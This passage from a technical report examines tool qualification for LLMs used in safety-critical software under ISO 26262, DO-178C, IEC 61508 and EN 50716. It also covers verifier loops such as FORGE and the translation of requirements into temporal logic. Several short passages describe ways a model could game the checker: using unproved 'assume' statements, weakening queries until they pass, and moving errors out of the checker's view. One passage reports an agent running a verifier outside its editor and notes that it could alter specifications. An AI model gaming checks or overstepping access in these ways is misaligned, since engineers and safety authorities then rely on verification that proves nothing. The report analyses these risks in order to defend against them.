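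Slotosch and colleagues point out that the DO-178C classification, unlike the ISO 26262 one, does not take account of detection elsewhere in the process. That is true of the level, which depends only on the criterion and the software, but verification determines whether the tool needs a level at all. A moderately good check could therefore bring an LLM from TCL3 to TCL2 in a car project but have no formal effect in an aircraft project. Pothon describes a narrow exception, a supplementary note in DO-330 that allows a lower level if other activities would probably detect the same errors and the authority agrees. Pothon doubts that the note will be any easier to apply than the rule it replaced.

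### IEC 61508 and EN 50716: classes T1 to T3

IEC 61508 sorts offline support tools, which run only during development, into three classes by how they can affect the executable code. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code, directly or indirectly. T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the executable code, as compilers do. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 for railway software in 2023, keeps these classes.

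The LLM that writes the braking code is T3 however many checkers follow it. Checkers can affect only the evidence stage, which comes after classification. Both standards require documentation that defines how a T2 or T3 tool behaves. For T3, IEC 61508 also requires evidence that the tool conforms to that documentation or, failing that, effective measures to control failures of the finished system that faults in the tool could cause. Slotosch and colleagues interpret this to mean that a T3 tool must always be qualified.

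The railway standard is more flexible because it also accepts evidence that the tool's output conforms to the output's specification, or that the process detects failures in that output. For the actual train, the prover's report on the braking code can therefore form part of the evidence for the LLM. IEC 61508 may become more flexible too. According to a reader's comment under Iskande's article, the drafters of the standard's third edition are trying to make verification of a tool's output a more explicit option.

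The T classes can understate the risk of an LLM that drafts only a hazard list. The model looks like a T1 tool because the list does not itself become code, but if the list omits a hazard, nobody will write the function that should control it. ISO 26262's definition of tool impact covers this case more easily, since the omission could leave an error in the item unnoticed.

| Standard | LLM code generator, output unchecked | Same generator, output fully checked | What changes the result |
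|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | TI2, TD3, TCL3: qualify | TI2, TD1, TCL1: no qualification | The worst-covered potential error |
| DO-178C, level A | Criterion 1, TQL-1: qualify | No qualification | Whether independent verification covers the output |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | T3: conformity evidence or control measures | T3, with the same duties | The tool's role; edition 3 may add output checks |
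| EN 50716, SIL 4 | T3: evidence missing | T3: the check supplies evidence | Whether the process detects failures in the output |

### Could a language model pass ISO 26262's four methods?

A team that cannot check the output would have to qualify the model itself. ISO 26262 offers four methods for this, and the choice depends on the tool confidence level (TCL) and the ASIL. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, the two most strongly recommended methods are validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard.

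To claim **increased confidence from use**, the team argues that the tool has already served the same purpose in comparable cases, under similar conditions and constraints. Under ISO 26262, this argument is valid only for the version used in those cases, so it is better suited to a model whose files the team can archive.

The amount of use needed is also large. If a model completes n independent and comparable tasks without an error, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. So 3,000 flawless modules would support a rate below one in a thousand, but only for similar modules. This bound also holds only if someone would have noticed any errors, which means that all 3,000 modules must have been properly verified. A team that can do that has less need to qualify the model.

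To evaluate a tool's development process, an assessor compares it with a recognised standard. For a compiler, a good process is evidence that the program meets its requirements. An LLM has no requirements about braking code, so a well-run training process gives little evidence that the model will write a correct timer. An assessor can still evaluate the ordinary software around the model, such as the parser and the program that assembles the prompt.

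Aviation regulators have a more promising approach, although they developed it for machine learning inside aircraft. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe EASA's "learning assurance", which examines how a developer selected the data, trained the model and showed that it works on new inputs. One objective requires developers to quantify bounds on the model's performance with unseen data. They may be able to do this for a small network with a defined input range, but nobody can state what complete and representative data would be for a general LLM trained on a large part of the public internet. Even for small networks, EASA does not initially accept applications at levels A and B.

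**Validation of the tool** requires evidence, usually from a test suite, that the assessed errors either do not occur or will be detected. A suite for the code generator might hold several hundred requirements with known correct behaviour, each worded in many ways. With a pinned model, a team could rerun the suite automatically at every version change. But the suite only samples an open-ended input space, and when an LLM passes a test, engineers cannot inspect a definite rule that produced the result, as they could with a compiler.

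The phrase "or will be detected" allows a team to treat the model and its checker as one tool that either returns accepted code or reports failure. The team can then validate the combined tool by feeding it bad drafts and confirming that it accepts none. This is feasible because the combined tool has a specification, even though the model has none. Under DO-330, a tool's requirements must similarly identify failure modes and define how the tool responds, so that it does not emit wrong output. However, nearly all the evidence for the combined tool is about the checker.

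**Development in accordance with a safety standard** would require the supplier to build the tool under ISO 26262, IEC 61508 or a comparable standard. These standards rely on tracing requirements through the design into the code and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that neither step works for neural networks. Tracing fails because nobody can read a numerical weight as the implementation of a requirement. Coverage fails because every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage and reveal almost nothing.

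A general-purpose LLM therefore cannot credibly be qualified at ASIL D today by any of the four methods. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, reaches the same conclusion for avionics, calling qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres's employer sells LLM-based tools to this industry, so the admission goes against its commercial interest. In the talk, Seres proposes labelling every AI-generated artefact as such and tracking whether someone has reviewed it.

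By contrast, Slotosch argues in *Using AI Agents in Contract-Based Design* that ISO 26262's existing tool clause is enough to assess AI agents used in development. The two positions are compatible, because a team can easily classify an LLM under Clause 11 but will normally find that it must either use checks to reach TCL1 or leave the tool out.

Version changes are a further reason to check every output, because such a check does not depend on which version of the tool produced it. The FAA expects an impact analysis whenever a qualified tool or its operating environment changes. IEC 61508 requires a project to qualify each new version, though evidence from the earlier one may carry over if significant new faults are unlikely. A customer of a hosted model cannot do the impact analysis, because the provider does not disclose what changed inside the model.

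### The argument from verified output

All three patterns therefore rest on the argument that a project may use an unqualified tool if it fully and independently verifies the tool's output. The argument is older than LLMs. The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that typical aerospace projects do not qualify their compilers, because tests of the finished software verify what the compiler produced. Programmers are not qualified in this sense either. The argument depends on four premises.

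- **Containment:** the tool can affect the product only through the output that someone verifies.
- **Coverage:** the verification examines every property of the output on which safety depends.
- **Independence:** whatever caused an error in the output does not also cause the verification to miss it.
- **Reliable verification:** the people or programs that verify can be trusted to find the errors they look for.

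EASA applied the argument to AI in a paper for the Asia-Pacific conference of civil aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026. It proposes a risk-based filter, suited to each aviation domain, for AI-based tools that approved organisations use. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If a safety-related activity relies on an output that has not been verified in this way, the project should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

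This is essentially the existing DO-178C rule. The statement matters because a major regulator extends the rule to AI tools without proposing a stricter one. However, it appears in a non-binding discussion paper, is cautiously worded ("may not require"), and leaves "fully" and "independently" undefined.

It also leaves out how often the tool is wrong, as do the classification schemes. Suppose a compiler mistranslates one module in 10,000 and the tests miss a tenth of those errors. One module in 100,000 then has an undetected error. If an LLM gets one module in 20 wrong and the tests miss the same share, the rate is one in 200. To match the compiler, the tests could miss no more than one LLM error in 5,000. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies wherever verification follows production. Verification that is good enough for a compiler may be far too weak for an LLM, so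 citing the compiler precedent is not enough to show that the verification is adequate.

A programmer is a closer comparison for an LLM, since programmers also make frequent mistakes and the verification steps in the standards exist to catch them. But those steps evolved around human mistakes. An LLM can make different ones and can produce code faster than reviewers can read it.

### What "fully" has to mean

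Pothon reads "fully" to mean that the verification covers all the objectives that apply to the output, based on DO-330's note on using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one. For source code, DO-178C's objectives include compliance with the detailed requirements and the software architecture, conformity to the coding standard, traceability, and accuracy, which extends to worst-case running time and memory use. "Fully" cannot mean trying every input, since regulators accept unqualified compilers on the basis of finite tests.

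A prover that checks only the brake command covers part of this list. The code could satisfy the formula and still take 0.8 seconds to run on the train's processor, which would make the brake command late. Full verification requires other checks to cover the remaining objectives, and a team should be able to show a table with at least one check for every objective.

Full coverage of the objectives still depends on the specification. The timer that restarts at every low reading meets its specification, so under ISO 26262 the restart isn't a tool error. The train may fail to brake even if the tool is TCL1 and every check passes.

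The output to be verified also differs between the patterns. An LLM-in-the-loop produces one source file, and a checker can process all of it. A specification front-end produces a formula, which a person has to read and judge in full. The output of a supervised agent is everything it changed, including files that its closing summary does not mention. A supervisor who looks at only a sample of the steps has not fully verified that output, so the agent would need qualification, which it cannot get. The project therefore has to verify the complete result before relying on it.

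Test equipment is easy to overlook here. Slotosch and colleagues describe a toolchain in which the same compiler translates both the product and the program that tests it. The tests will very likely catch a mistranslated product, but a mistranslated test program may let a fault in the product pass. An LLM that writes the braking code and also edits the test scripts creates the same risk.

### What "independently" has to mean

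An independent check must not fail for the same reason as the thing it checks. In Seres's example of temperature-sensor software, an LLM generates a unit test for a conversion function. The test gets its expected value by calling that same function, so it compares the function with itself and can never fail. It would still appear as a pass in a test report and raise the measured coverage.

The DO-330 note that Pothon summarises gives a team four things to examine when a qualified tool checks an unqualified one:

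- whether the check covers all the objectives that apply to the output;
- whether the checking tool runs with the right configuration and setup;
- whether a single error could affect both tools;
- whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the checking tool.

The last point repeats the containment premise, which the interface contract can satisfy by denying the LLM write access to the prover's settings.

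Common errors are harder to exclude. DO-330's remedies are separate teams, separate development processes and dissimilar technical approaches. A prover differs from an LLM in all three respects, so it is a good tool to pair with one. A second LLM is a weaker choice because, although two vendors employ separate teams, their models use similar methods and have probably learned from much of the same public text. Both could easily read "speed" as measured speed. Slotosch and colleagues give a similar example from conventional tools, where two compilers from different suppliers contain the same commercial parser and so can share its faults. The reader who commented on Iskande's article suggests having diverse tools produce the same output and comparing the results. With two LLMs, disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement would be only weak evidence that the output is correct.

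Human reviewers can also lose their independence, because a reviewer who wrote the prompt has already decided what the requirement means. At the higher levels, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to carry out the verification for certain objectives. For model-written code, it seems sensible to treat the person who prompted the model as the author. EASA's paper warns, in another context, that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The number of errors reviewers find has to be measured.

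However the tools are arranged, they all depend on the same requirement, so the verified-output argument covers only errors that the tool introduces. Engineers have to validate the requirement itself to catch errors that were already in it.

### Where the drafts stand

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, is the document most likely to give LLM tools their own rules. Part 1 sets requirements, Part 2 contains guidance, and Part 3 gives examples of application. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, experts from the international committees for AI and for functional safety are writing the series jointly. The ISO/IEC project record shows that the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

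In June 2026, ELISA, an open-source project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed ISO 22440 as a draft. Its slides mention an Appendix C on the classification and qualification of AI tools. That appendix could settle several of the points above, such as whether a tool's error rate should affect its classification and whether one model may verify another. Projects can't claim conformity with ISO 22440 until ISO and IEC publish it, and even then it will be a technical specification, which carries less weight than a full international standard.

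The forthcoming avionics standard on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, does not address whether a development tool must be qualified, though engineers sometimes expect it to. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the scope of the draft as aeronautical systems and equipment implemented with machine learning. The first issue is limited to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, at level C or below. An LLM that drafts conventional level A code falls outside this scope because the LLM is a development tool, the code it drafts does not use machine learning, and level A is more critical than level C. According to ELISA, publication has slipped from June 2026 to the end of that year.

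The closest thing to a tool rule in this area is an EASA objective on model training environments. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that a project must identify its training environment and qualify it if the project claims certification credit for it. The objective follows the logic of DO-330, but it covers tools that produce a neural network for an aircraft, not a neural network used as a tool. EASA's first proposed rules on AI also leave generative systems to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

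DO-330, which dates from 2011, still governs development tools in avionics. The EUROCAE working group revising its European equivalent has a target publication date of 30 June 2029 (*WG-117*). An avionics team that wants to use an LLM before then has to argue its case from the 2011 text, and that case will depend on how completely and independently the team verifies the model's output.

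## LLM-in-the-loop: the model drafts and a checker decides

Of the three patterns, LLM-in-the-loop uses the argument from verified output most directly. A team can treat the model as an unreliable source of candidates and put its assurance effort into the checker and the specification.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose an engineer has accepted the braking formula, and the software reads the speed every 0.1 seconds. An uninterrupted half second at more than 5 km/h above the limit then corresponds to six consecutive readings above that threshold. The model drafts a C file that counts these readings but issues the brake command only when the count exceeds six, which is one reading too late.

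Next, a tool translates the draft into a form that a checker can analyze. Amilon and colleagues use Frama-C, an analysis platform for C programs, to turn the code and its specification into proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all hold if the code meets the specification. Automated solvers then try to prove each one. For two truck modules written by Scania's engineers, Frama-C generated 86 and 80 obligations. A model checker instead searches for a violation of the specification.

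A model checker would reject the draft braking code and return a counterexample in which the train travels at 106 km/h under a limit of 100 for six readings and the brake stays off. Other checkers give less helpful feedback. A deductive prover may name only the clause it could not prove, and the theorem prover Isabelle leaves an unproved formula that few programmers could interpret.

The model therefore needs feedback in a more usable form. FORGE (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the pipeline for Java programs mentioned earlier, turns each rejection into a record containing the type of issue, an excerpt from the checker's output, the relevant lines of source code and a suggested fix. For the braking code, the record might contain the line with the comparison and a note that the command must come on at the sixth reading.

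The model then edits the draft, and every check runs again because a repair can break something that passed before. The loop stops when all the checkers accept the same draft or when it reaches a set number of attempts.

### The contract for this pattern

The output grammar should restrict the LLM to a subset of the programming language that the tools can translate reliably. FORGE's strict Java rules require a controller to have a single method for each step, built as a chain of if-else branches over its operating modes, with a second chain inside each mode for the possible transitions. The rules also require named conditions and forbid several compact constructs, such as lambdas and streams. The translator finds the state machine by recognising these patterns, so code in another style would either stop it or produce a distorted model. Safety engineers are used to such restrictions from MISRA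 C, a set of rules that keeps error-prone features of C out of critical software.

Coding rules need a checker even when they are in the prompt. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for checksum code that complied fully with MISRA C++. A static analysis tool found between 13 and 67 violations in each program. Newer models do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a gearbox module for Amilon and colleagues that passed every check, including the MISRA rules, while the engineers' own version had six violations of required rules. But in FORGE's main experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, the program that enforces the Java rules still flagged the first draft in 10 of 15 runs. Such a checker requires few resources and identifies the exact line the model needs to change.

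The subset also has to exclude ways of bypassing the proof. Many verification languages have a statement that makes the prover accept a condition without proving it. Engineers use it while a proof is unfinished, but a model that is allowed to write its own annotations could use it to assume what it has to prove. The annotations a model does need, such as loop invariants, are harmless because the prover checks them too.

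The contract must also cover the case where no draft passes, which does not necessarily mean that every draft is wrong. Amilon and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o write a module that monitors steering fluid. All three drafts they report compiled and met the interface contract, but the prover timed out on each after 600 seconds. It had proved the engineers' version in 8.4 seconds. Sonnet's drafts were about twice as long as that version, so they may have been correct but too complicated to prove.

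If the last permitted attempt fails, the responsible engineer has to find out whether the drafts are wrong, the prover is too weak to verify them, or no program could meet the specification. The engineer can give the prover more time, ask for simpler code or write the module by hand, and the result goes through the same checks. If the specification is wrong, its owner corrects it, and drafts accepted under the old version are no longer accepted. The contract should not let anyone relax the specification just to end a run of rejections.

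### FORGE: one Java program and three verifiers

FORGE is the most complete published trial of this pattern among the systems discussed here. The LLM writes Java from a list of requirements. The pipeline then extracts a formal model from the code and generates input for three verifiers. Dafny checks individual transitions against preconditions and postconditions. FDR4 searches the whole state machine for deadlocks and endless internal cycles. Isabelle proves that certain properties hold in every state and that every state has an available transition.

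Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on three published robotics systems, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. They compared the full loop with two reduced versions. In the single-pass version, the model wrote the program once without feedback. In the compile-only version, the model could see and repair errors up to the generation of the formal models, but it could not see the verifiers' results.

| | SRanger | Last Response Engine | Chemical Detector |
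|---|---|---|---|
| System | Ground robot that avoids obstacles | Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | Robot that searches for a gas leak |
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Full loop: runs accepted | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Full loop: passes needed | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Single pass: runs accepted | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Compile-only: runs that would pass every verifier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

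The full loop needed a median of two passes, and the largest system needed no more passes than the smallest. No repair undid an earlier one. Excluding the model's writing time, a run took about 2 to 15 minutes. The slow runs were those in which Isabelle searched for a proof that did not exist.

The single-pass result probably makes the model look worse than it is. All ten SRanger programs contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, which is a problem for the verification tools but would presumably not affect the robot. All ten Chemical Detector programs failed to compile, yet in the full loop at least four of the five first drafts for the same system reached the verifiers, so the two experiments may have started from slightly different conditions. The compile-only comparison is better evidence that the verifiers' feedback matters, because it changed only that feedback.

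That comparison also showed what the team would lose by dropping a verifier. In six of the 15 runs only Dafny objected to the final program, and in two only Isabelle did. FDR4 never objected alone. Wei and colleagues list the defects that each verifier can detect:

| Defect | Dafny | FDR4 | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transition violates its precondition or postcondition | Detects | Misses | Misses |
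| The controller reaches a mode in which it refuses every event | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| The controller cycles internally without end | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| No operation covers some state | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| A property that should hold in every state fails | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| The statement to prove is trivially true | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The last row describes a problem that occurred in FORGE. Its original templates generated some obligations that consisted only of the word "true", which any prover accepts. Without a correction, the first draft would have counted as verified. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates and added an audit that searches for such empty statements. The audit recognises only two simple forms, so it would miss a braking requirement that applies only when the train is both above and below the limit, which can never happen.

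FORGE's verification also covers less than the number of requirements suggests. For the Chemical Detector's 81 requirements, Dafny verified eight methods and Isabelle proved nine lemmas. The pipeline checks that some code is marked as implementing each requirement, but Wei and colleagues concede that this detects missing implementations and not incorrect ones. The templates also derive the Dafny contracts from the generated Java. If a braking program written this way used 50 km/h where the requirement has 5, the extracted contract would presumably also contain 50, and the proof would succeed. FORGE's proofs are therefore stronger evidence that a controller is internally consistent than that it meets its requirements.

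Even if the fifteen successful runs were independent, they would still be compatible with a loop that fails to finish 18 per cent of the time. All three systems are reactive robot controllers from the same family of case studies, and the experiment used only one vendor's model. More importantly for safety, it measured how often the loop finishes, not how often an accepted program is wrong.

### Who controls the specification

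A checker can only be as strict as its specification, so it matters whether the model can influence that specification. Amilon and colleagues separate the model from the specification most clearly. Engineers write each module's formal specification before the model drafts anything, and the drafts have no effect on it. Specifying and verifying a module of roughly a hundred lines of code takes about two person-weeks, so the model saves engineers the less time-consuming part of the work.

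In *UPPAAi*, by contrast, the LLM writes both the system model and the queries that UPPAAL checks, so a correct verdict may not show that the system meets its requirements. The paper warns that an LLM may construct the wrong abstraction, state a property that is trivially true, or weaken a query until it passes. As with LLM-written tests, this counts as LLM-in-the-loop only once an engineer has accepted and locked the queries.

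The case studies nevertheless show how much an external checker adds to an LLM's own reasoning. In one session, Claude examined a conveyor belt that sorts red and black boxes. UPPAAL confirmed that some black boxes ended up in the wrong place, because a second box reset the timer before the first had reached the piston. Claude gave each black box its own timer, and the property then held. To make sure the query could detect a faulty design, Claude also checked versions with too few timers, and UPPAAL rejected them.

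UPPAAL also contradicted Claude's predictions. In a study of network timing, Claude put the chance of a missed deadline at 1 in 64. UPPAAL's statistical engine estimated it at between 2.7 and 3.8 per cent, and an exhaustive search then found a second failing combination, which made the chance 2 in 64. In another session, Claude expected that removing a time limit from a protocol would let two processes enter a critical section together. Mutual exclusion still held, but the protocol could now deadlock. Claude's explanations would probably have convinced a newcomer in both cases. Each case was a single session, so they show that such corrections happen but not how often errors remain.

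FORGE falls between the two because people write the requirements, but much of what the verifiers check comes from the model's own code. A team using FORGE for the braking function could have its engineers write a contract that includes the 5 km/h threshold, and have Dafny check the extracted program against that as well.

### How many accepted drafts are wrong

Even with a fixed specification, a checker may accept some drafts that violate it. Let q be the share of drafts that are correct, a the probability that the checker accepts a correct draft, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Out of all drafts, a share qa are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − q)b are wrong and accepted. The wrong share among accepted drafts is therefore

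(1 − q)b / ((1 − q)b + qa).

The following values are illustrative and assume a = 1, so the checker never rejects a correct draft.

| Share of correct drafts (q) | Checker accepts 2% of wrong drafts | Checker accepts 0.1% of wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.9% |

With the same checker, the share of accepted drafts that are wrong is thus more than ten times higher when the model is poor at the task. Rejecting correct drafts also raises this share. If the prover times out on half of the correct drafts (a = 0.5), the wrong share at q = 0.1 and b = 0.02 rises from 15 to 26 per cent.

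A team can also work backwards from a target. If no more than one accepted draft in 10,000 may be wrong, and 60 per cent of drafts are correct, the checker may accept at most about one wrong draft in 6,700. To show this by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, the team would have to give the checker about 20,000 independent wrong drafts, and it would have to reject them all. Most teams would therefore have to rely mainly on arguments about how the checker works to support a very small b.

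Retrying makes it more likely that some draft passes, but it does not improve these shares. If every draft has the same chance of being correct, and the checker rejects four before accepting the fifth, the fifth is as likely to be wrong as an accepted first draft. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using unit tests as the checker.

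*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) separates the two effects by expressing the probability of getting a correct accepted draft within N attempts as the probability that the checker accepts any draft, multiplied by the share of accepted drafts that are correct. As N grows, the first factor approaches 1 and the second stays the same. Suppose 10 per cent of drafts are correct (q = 0.1), and the checker accepts every correct draft (a = 1) and 2 per cent of wrong ones (b = 0.02). A single attempt then yields a wrong accepted draft 1.8 per cent of the time. Ten attempts do so 11 per cent of the time, because the loop is much more likely to end with an acceptance. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero.

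Because real tasks differ in difficulty, a draft accepted after many attempts is more likely to be wrong than one accepted early. Suppose half the modules in a project are easy (q = 0.6) and half are hard (q = 0.1), with a and b as before. Then 3.6 per cent of drafts accepted at the first attempt are wrong, compared with 13 per cent of those accepted at the fifth, because most of the easy modules have already passed and the hard ones remain. The provenance log already records the number of attempts, so a team could send late acceptances for additional review with little extra effort.

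Feedback can change both q and b, because a redraft builds on the previous attempt instead of starting fresh. A good counterexample raises q, and FORGE's results suggest that the effect can be large. But feedback also reveals what the checker examines. A model that revises its code until the checker reports no errors may remove the error, or it may move it somewhere the checker does not examine, which raises b. Neither Stroebl and colleagues nor Iyengar studied loops with this kind of feedback, so a team would have to measure both effects on its own tasks.

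A better model also helps less than its higher q suggests. Iyengar found on three programming benchmarks that wrong programs passed the tests more often when they came from stronger models, presumably because those models make subtler errors. If a new model raised q from 0.6 to 0.9 but also raised b from 0.02 to 0.1, the wrong share would fall only from 1.3 to 1.1 per cent. A team should therefore measure b again whenever it changes the model, even if the checker stays the same.

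### How many attempts the loop takes

Teams also need to know when to stop retrying, and *The 4/δ Bound* offers a formula for this. It divides the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding the invariants that the proof needs, and completing the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and a failed stage is retried, so each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average and all four take 4/δ. The average total is eight attempts at δ = 0.5 and five at δ = 0.8.

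The derivation is correct, but its assumptions are demanding. δ must be the same at every stage and constant over time, and earlier failures must not affect later attempts. The process can never return to an earlier stage, although a failed proof often means the code has to change. δ must also be greater than zero, so the theorem excludes specifications that no program can meet and proofs that the solver cannot find. The steering fluid drafts that ran out of time show why this exclusion matters.

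The paper reports over 90,000 trials in which every run reached verification. In these trials, a program added up random numbers drawn from the distributions that the theorem assumes, without using an LLM or a verifier. All the trials together took about a tenth of a second. The close match between trials and theory therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the assumptions. The paper acknowledges that tests with real LLMs are still to come and that δ may drift during a run.

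No FORGE run moved backwards, which fits the theorem's assumptions. But the theorem also assumes a constant chance of success, independent of earlier failures. That seems unlikely here, because none of the 15 first drafts passed every check, while 12 of the 15 second drafts did. The model evidently used the feedback, which is the main reason for having a loop, and the theorem doesn't account for it.

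The paper also gives a formula for the risk of a very long run, but teams should not use it to limit the number of attempts. At δ = 0.5, the theorem's assumptions imply a 17 per cent chance of needing more than ten attempts, while the formula gives less than 1 per cent. A limit based on that figure would stop many runs that were about to succeed. It is safer to base the limit on records of how many attempts successful runs take on similar modules.

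None of this affects the wrong share among accepted drafts. A loop that always finishes quickly may do so because its checker is lenient.

### The assurance argument

The argument for this pattern is that an accepted draft is safe to use if the checker is sound, the translation preserves the draft's meaning, the checks cover everything safety depends on, nothing reaches the product without passing them, and the specification is correct.

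A checker is sound if it never accepts a draft that violates the specification, which makes b zero. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as sound, but checkers are programs and have bugs too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that researchers found fifty bugs in Frama-C by testing it on many generated programs, and that its developers then fixed them. The same technique exposed soundness bugs in commercial tools that hardware companies rely on to approve chip designs.

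Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, tested the reliability of Simulink Design Verifier, a model checker for the block diagrams from which many vehicle and aircraft controllers start. The 2025 version agreed with the Simulink simulator on 96 per cent of 2,168 small generated models. In nearly all the other cases it rejected infinite numbers, which is harmless. In a harder comparison, it agreed with a second model checker 90 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements were timeouts or undecided results, but in 101 cases Design Verifier reported that a property was valid although a run that reached infinity violated it. Braking software could reach infinity if it calculated speed by dividing a distance by a time of zero.

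These figures do not estimate b for ordinary drafts, because the tests deliberately used extreme values. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* expresses some doubt that bugs in such tools pose much real danger. A wrong draft escapes only if its error coincides with a fault in the checker, which is probably rare for code that people write. It may be less rare in a loop, because the model keeps changing its code until the checker accepts it. The best safeguard against checker faults is a second checker that works differently. Ishii and colleagues found the 101 cases by comparing two checkers, and the comparison also revealed many bugs in the one they had worked on.

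FORGE's weakest premise is that its translation is correct. The verifiers check models that about 9,200 lines of transformation scripts extract from the Java program, so an error in those scripts could leave a fault in the program out of the model. Wei and colleagues can show that the scripts produce identical output every time, but they have no argument yet that the output means the same as the Java. They describe the result as evidence for an engineer to review. Frama-C relies less on translation because it analyses the C code itself. A team can also run the program and the extracted model on the same inputs and compare the results, which would expose many translation errors but not prove that none remain.

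After the checker accepts the source code, a compiler translates it into machine code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* points out that neither code review nor formal verification catches a bug introduced by the compiler. The compiled braking function therefore still needs ordinary tests on the train's own processor, even after a complete proof.

A checker covers only what someone has formalised. FORGE's three verifiers, for example, each missed defects that another detected, and all three accepted empty statements. A team can test its coverage by planting errors and confirming that some check rejects each one. It might change the threshold from 5 to 50 km/h, remove the timer, reverse the comparison and delay the brake command. *UPPAAi* recommends the same for queries, and advises trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken model. Planted errors reveal only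 the kinds of gaps that someone thought of, so the team still needs the table of checks for every objective, with tests or reviews where no checker applies.

Access rights mostly determine whether the checker can be bypassed. During the network study in *UPPAAi*, the coding agent searched the computer for UPPAAL's command-line verifier and ran it outside the editor. This was useful, and nobody had forbidden it, but the same freedom would let an agent change a specification or the checker's settings. People can also bypass the checker, for instance by correcting a line after the proof. The build system can prevent both kinds of bypass by computing a digital fingerprint of each accepted file, together with its specification and the checker's settings, and rejecting any file whose fingerprint does not match.

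Even a perfect checker would accept the restarting timer, because the specification allows it. This problem arose in practice with the steering fluid module, whose written requirements were so poor that Amilon and colleagues had to consult the existing code to find out what the engineers had meant. A team building a new module would have no such code.

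## LLM as specification front-end: the model translates and conventional tools do the rest

In the specification front-end pattern, the model translates requirements into a formal specification, and conventional tools do the analysis. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, note that expertise in formal methods is scarce and expensive, so organisations skip formal analysis or reserve it for a few requirements. If a model can translate the rest, a team can use its provers and solvers on far more of the system. As in the LLM-in-the-loop pattern, even a perfect checker cannot make up for a wrong specification, so the results depend on how faithful the model's translations are.

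### From sentence to formula to tool

Once an engineer has confirmed the model's translation of an approved requirement into a formula, a conventional tool works from that formula. A prover or model checker checks whether a program or design satisfies it. A synthesiser constructs a program or controller that does. A solver searches for values that satisfy or violate a set of constraints, so it can check a whole track database against a rule.

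The damage from a wrong formula depends on the tool that uses it. If a programmer wrote the braking code from the original sentence, a prover may fail to prove that the code satisfies the wrong formula, and an engineer investigating the failure may find the mistake. A synthesiser builds the mistake into the controller without any such warning. A solver with a wrong rule accepts bad data or rejects good data. These differences also affect the model's tool class under EN 50716. A model whose formulas are used only for verification resembles a T2 tool, whereas one whose formulas feed a synthesiser belongs in T3.

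NASA's requirements tool FRET already translates a restricted form of English into temporal logic by fixed rules, without an LLM. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, point out that engineers still have to rewrite each requirement in the restricted language and link its terms to program variables by hand. A team could have an LLM do the rewriting, and the engineer who checks the meaning would then read restricted English instead of a formula.

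### One sentence, two formulas

The phrase "for more than 0.5 seconds" in the braking requirement can mean half a second without interruption, as in the formula given earlier, or half a second in total. Temporal logic can express the uninterrupted reading directly. Let p mean that the measured speed is more than 5 km/h above the limit, and let b mean that the brake command is on. G stands for "at every moment", and H[0, 0.5] for "throughout the last 0.5 seconds". The continuous reading is:

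G( H[0, 0.5] p → b )

The cumulative reading needs something extra, because standard temporal logic has no operator that adds up time. Wang and colleagues have their model generate auxiliary variables for such cases, for example to count events. Let n be the number of readings in the last second for which p is true. With six readings as the threshold, as before, the cumulative reading is:

G( n ≥ 6 → b )

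The two formulas give different results for the noisy sensor from the earlier sections. Suppose the limit is 100 km/h, so p is true above 105, and every fourth reading is too low.

| Time (s) | Measured speed (km/h) | Consecutive readings above 105 | Readings above 105 in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 107 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 107 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 107 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 104 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 107 | 1 | 4 |
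| 0.5 | 107 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 107 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 104 | 0 | 6 |

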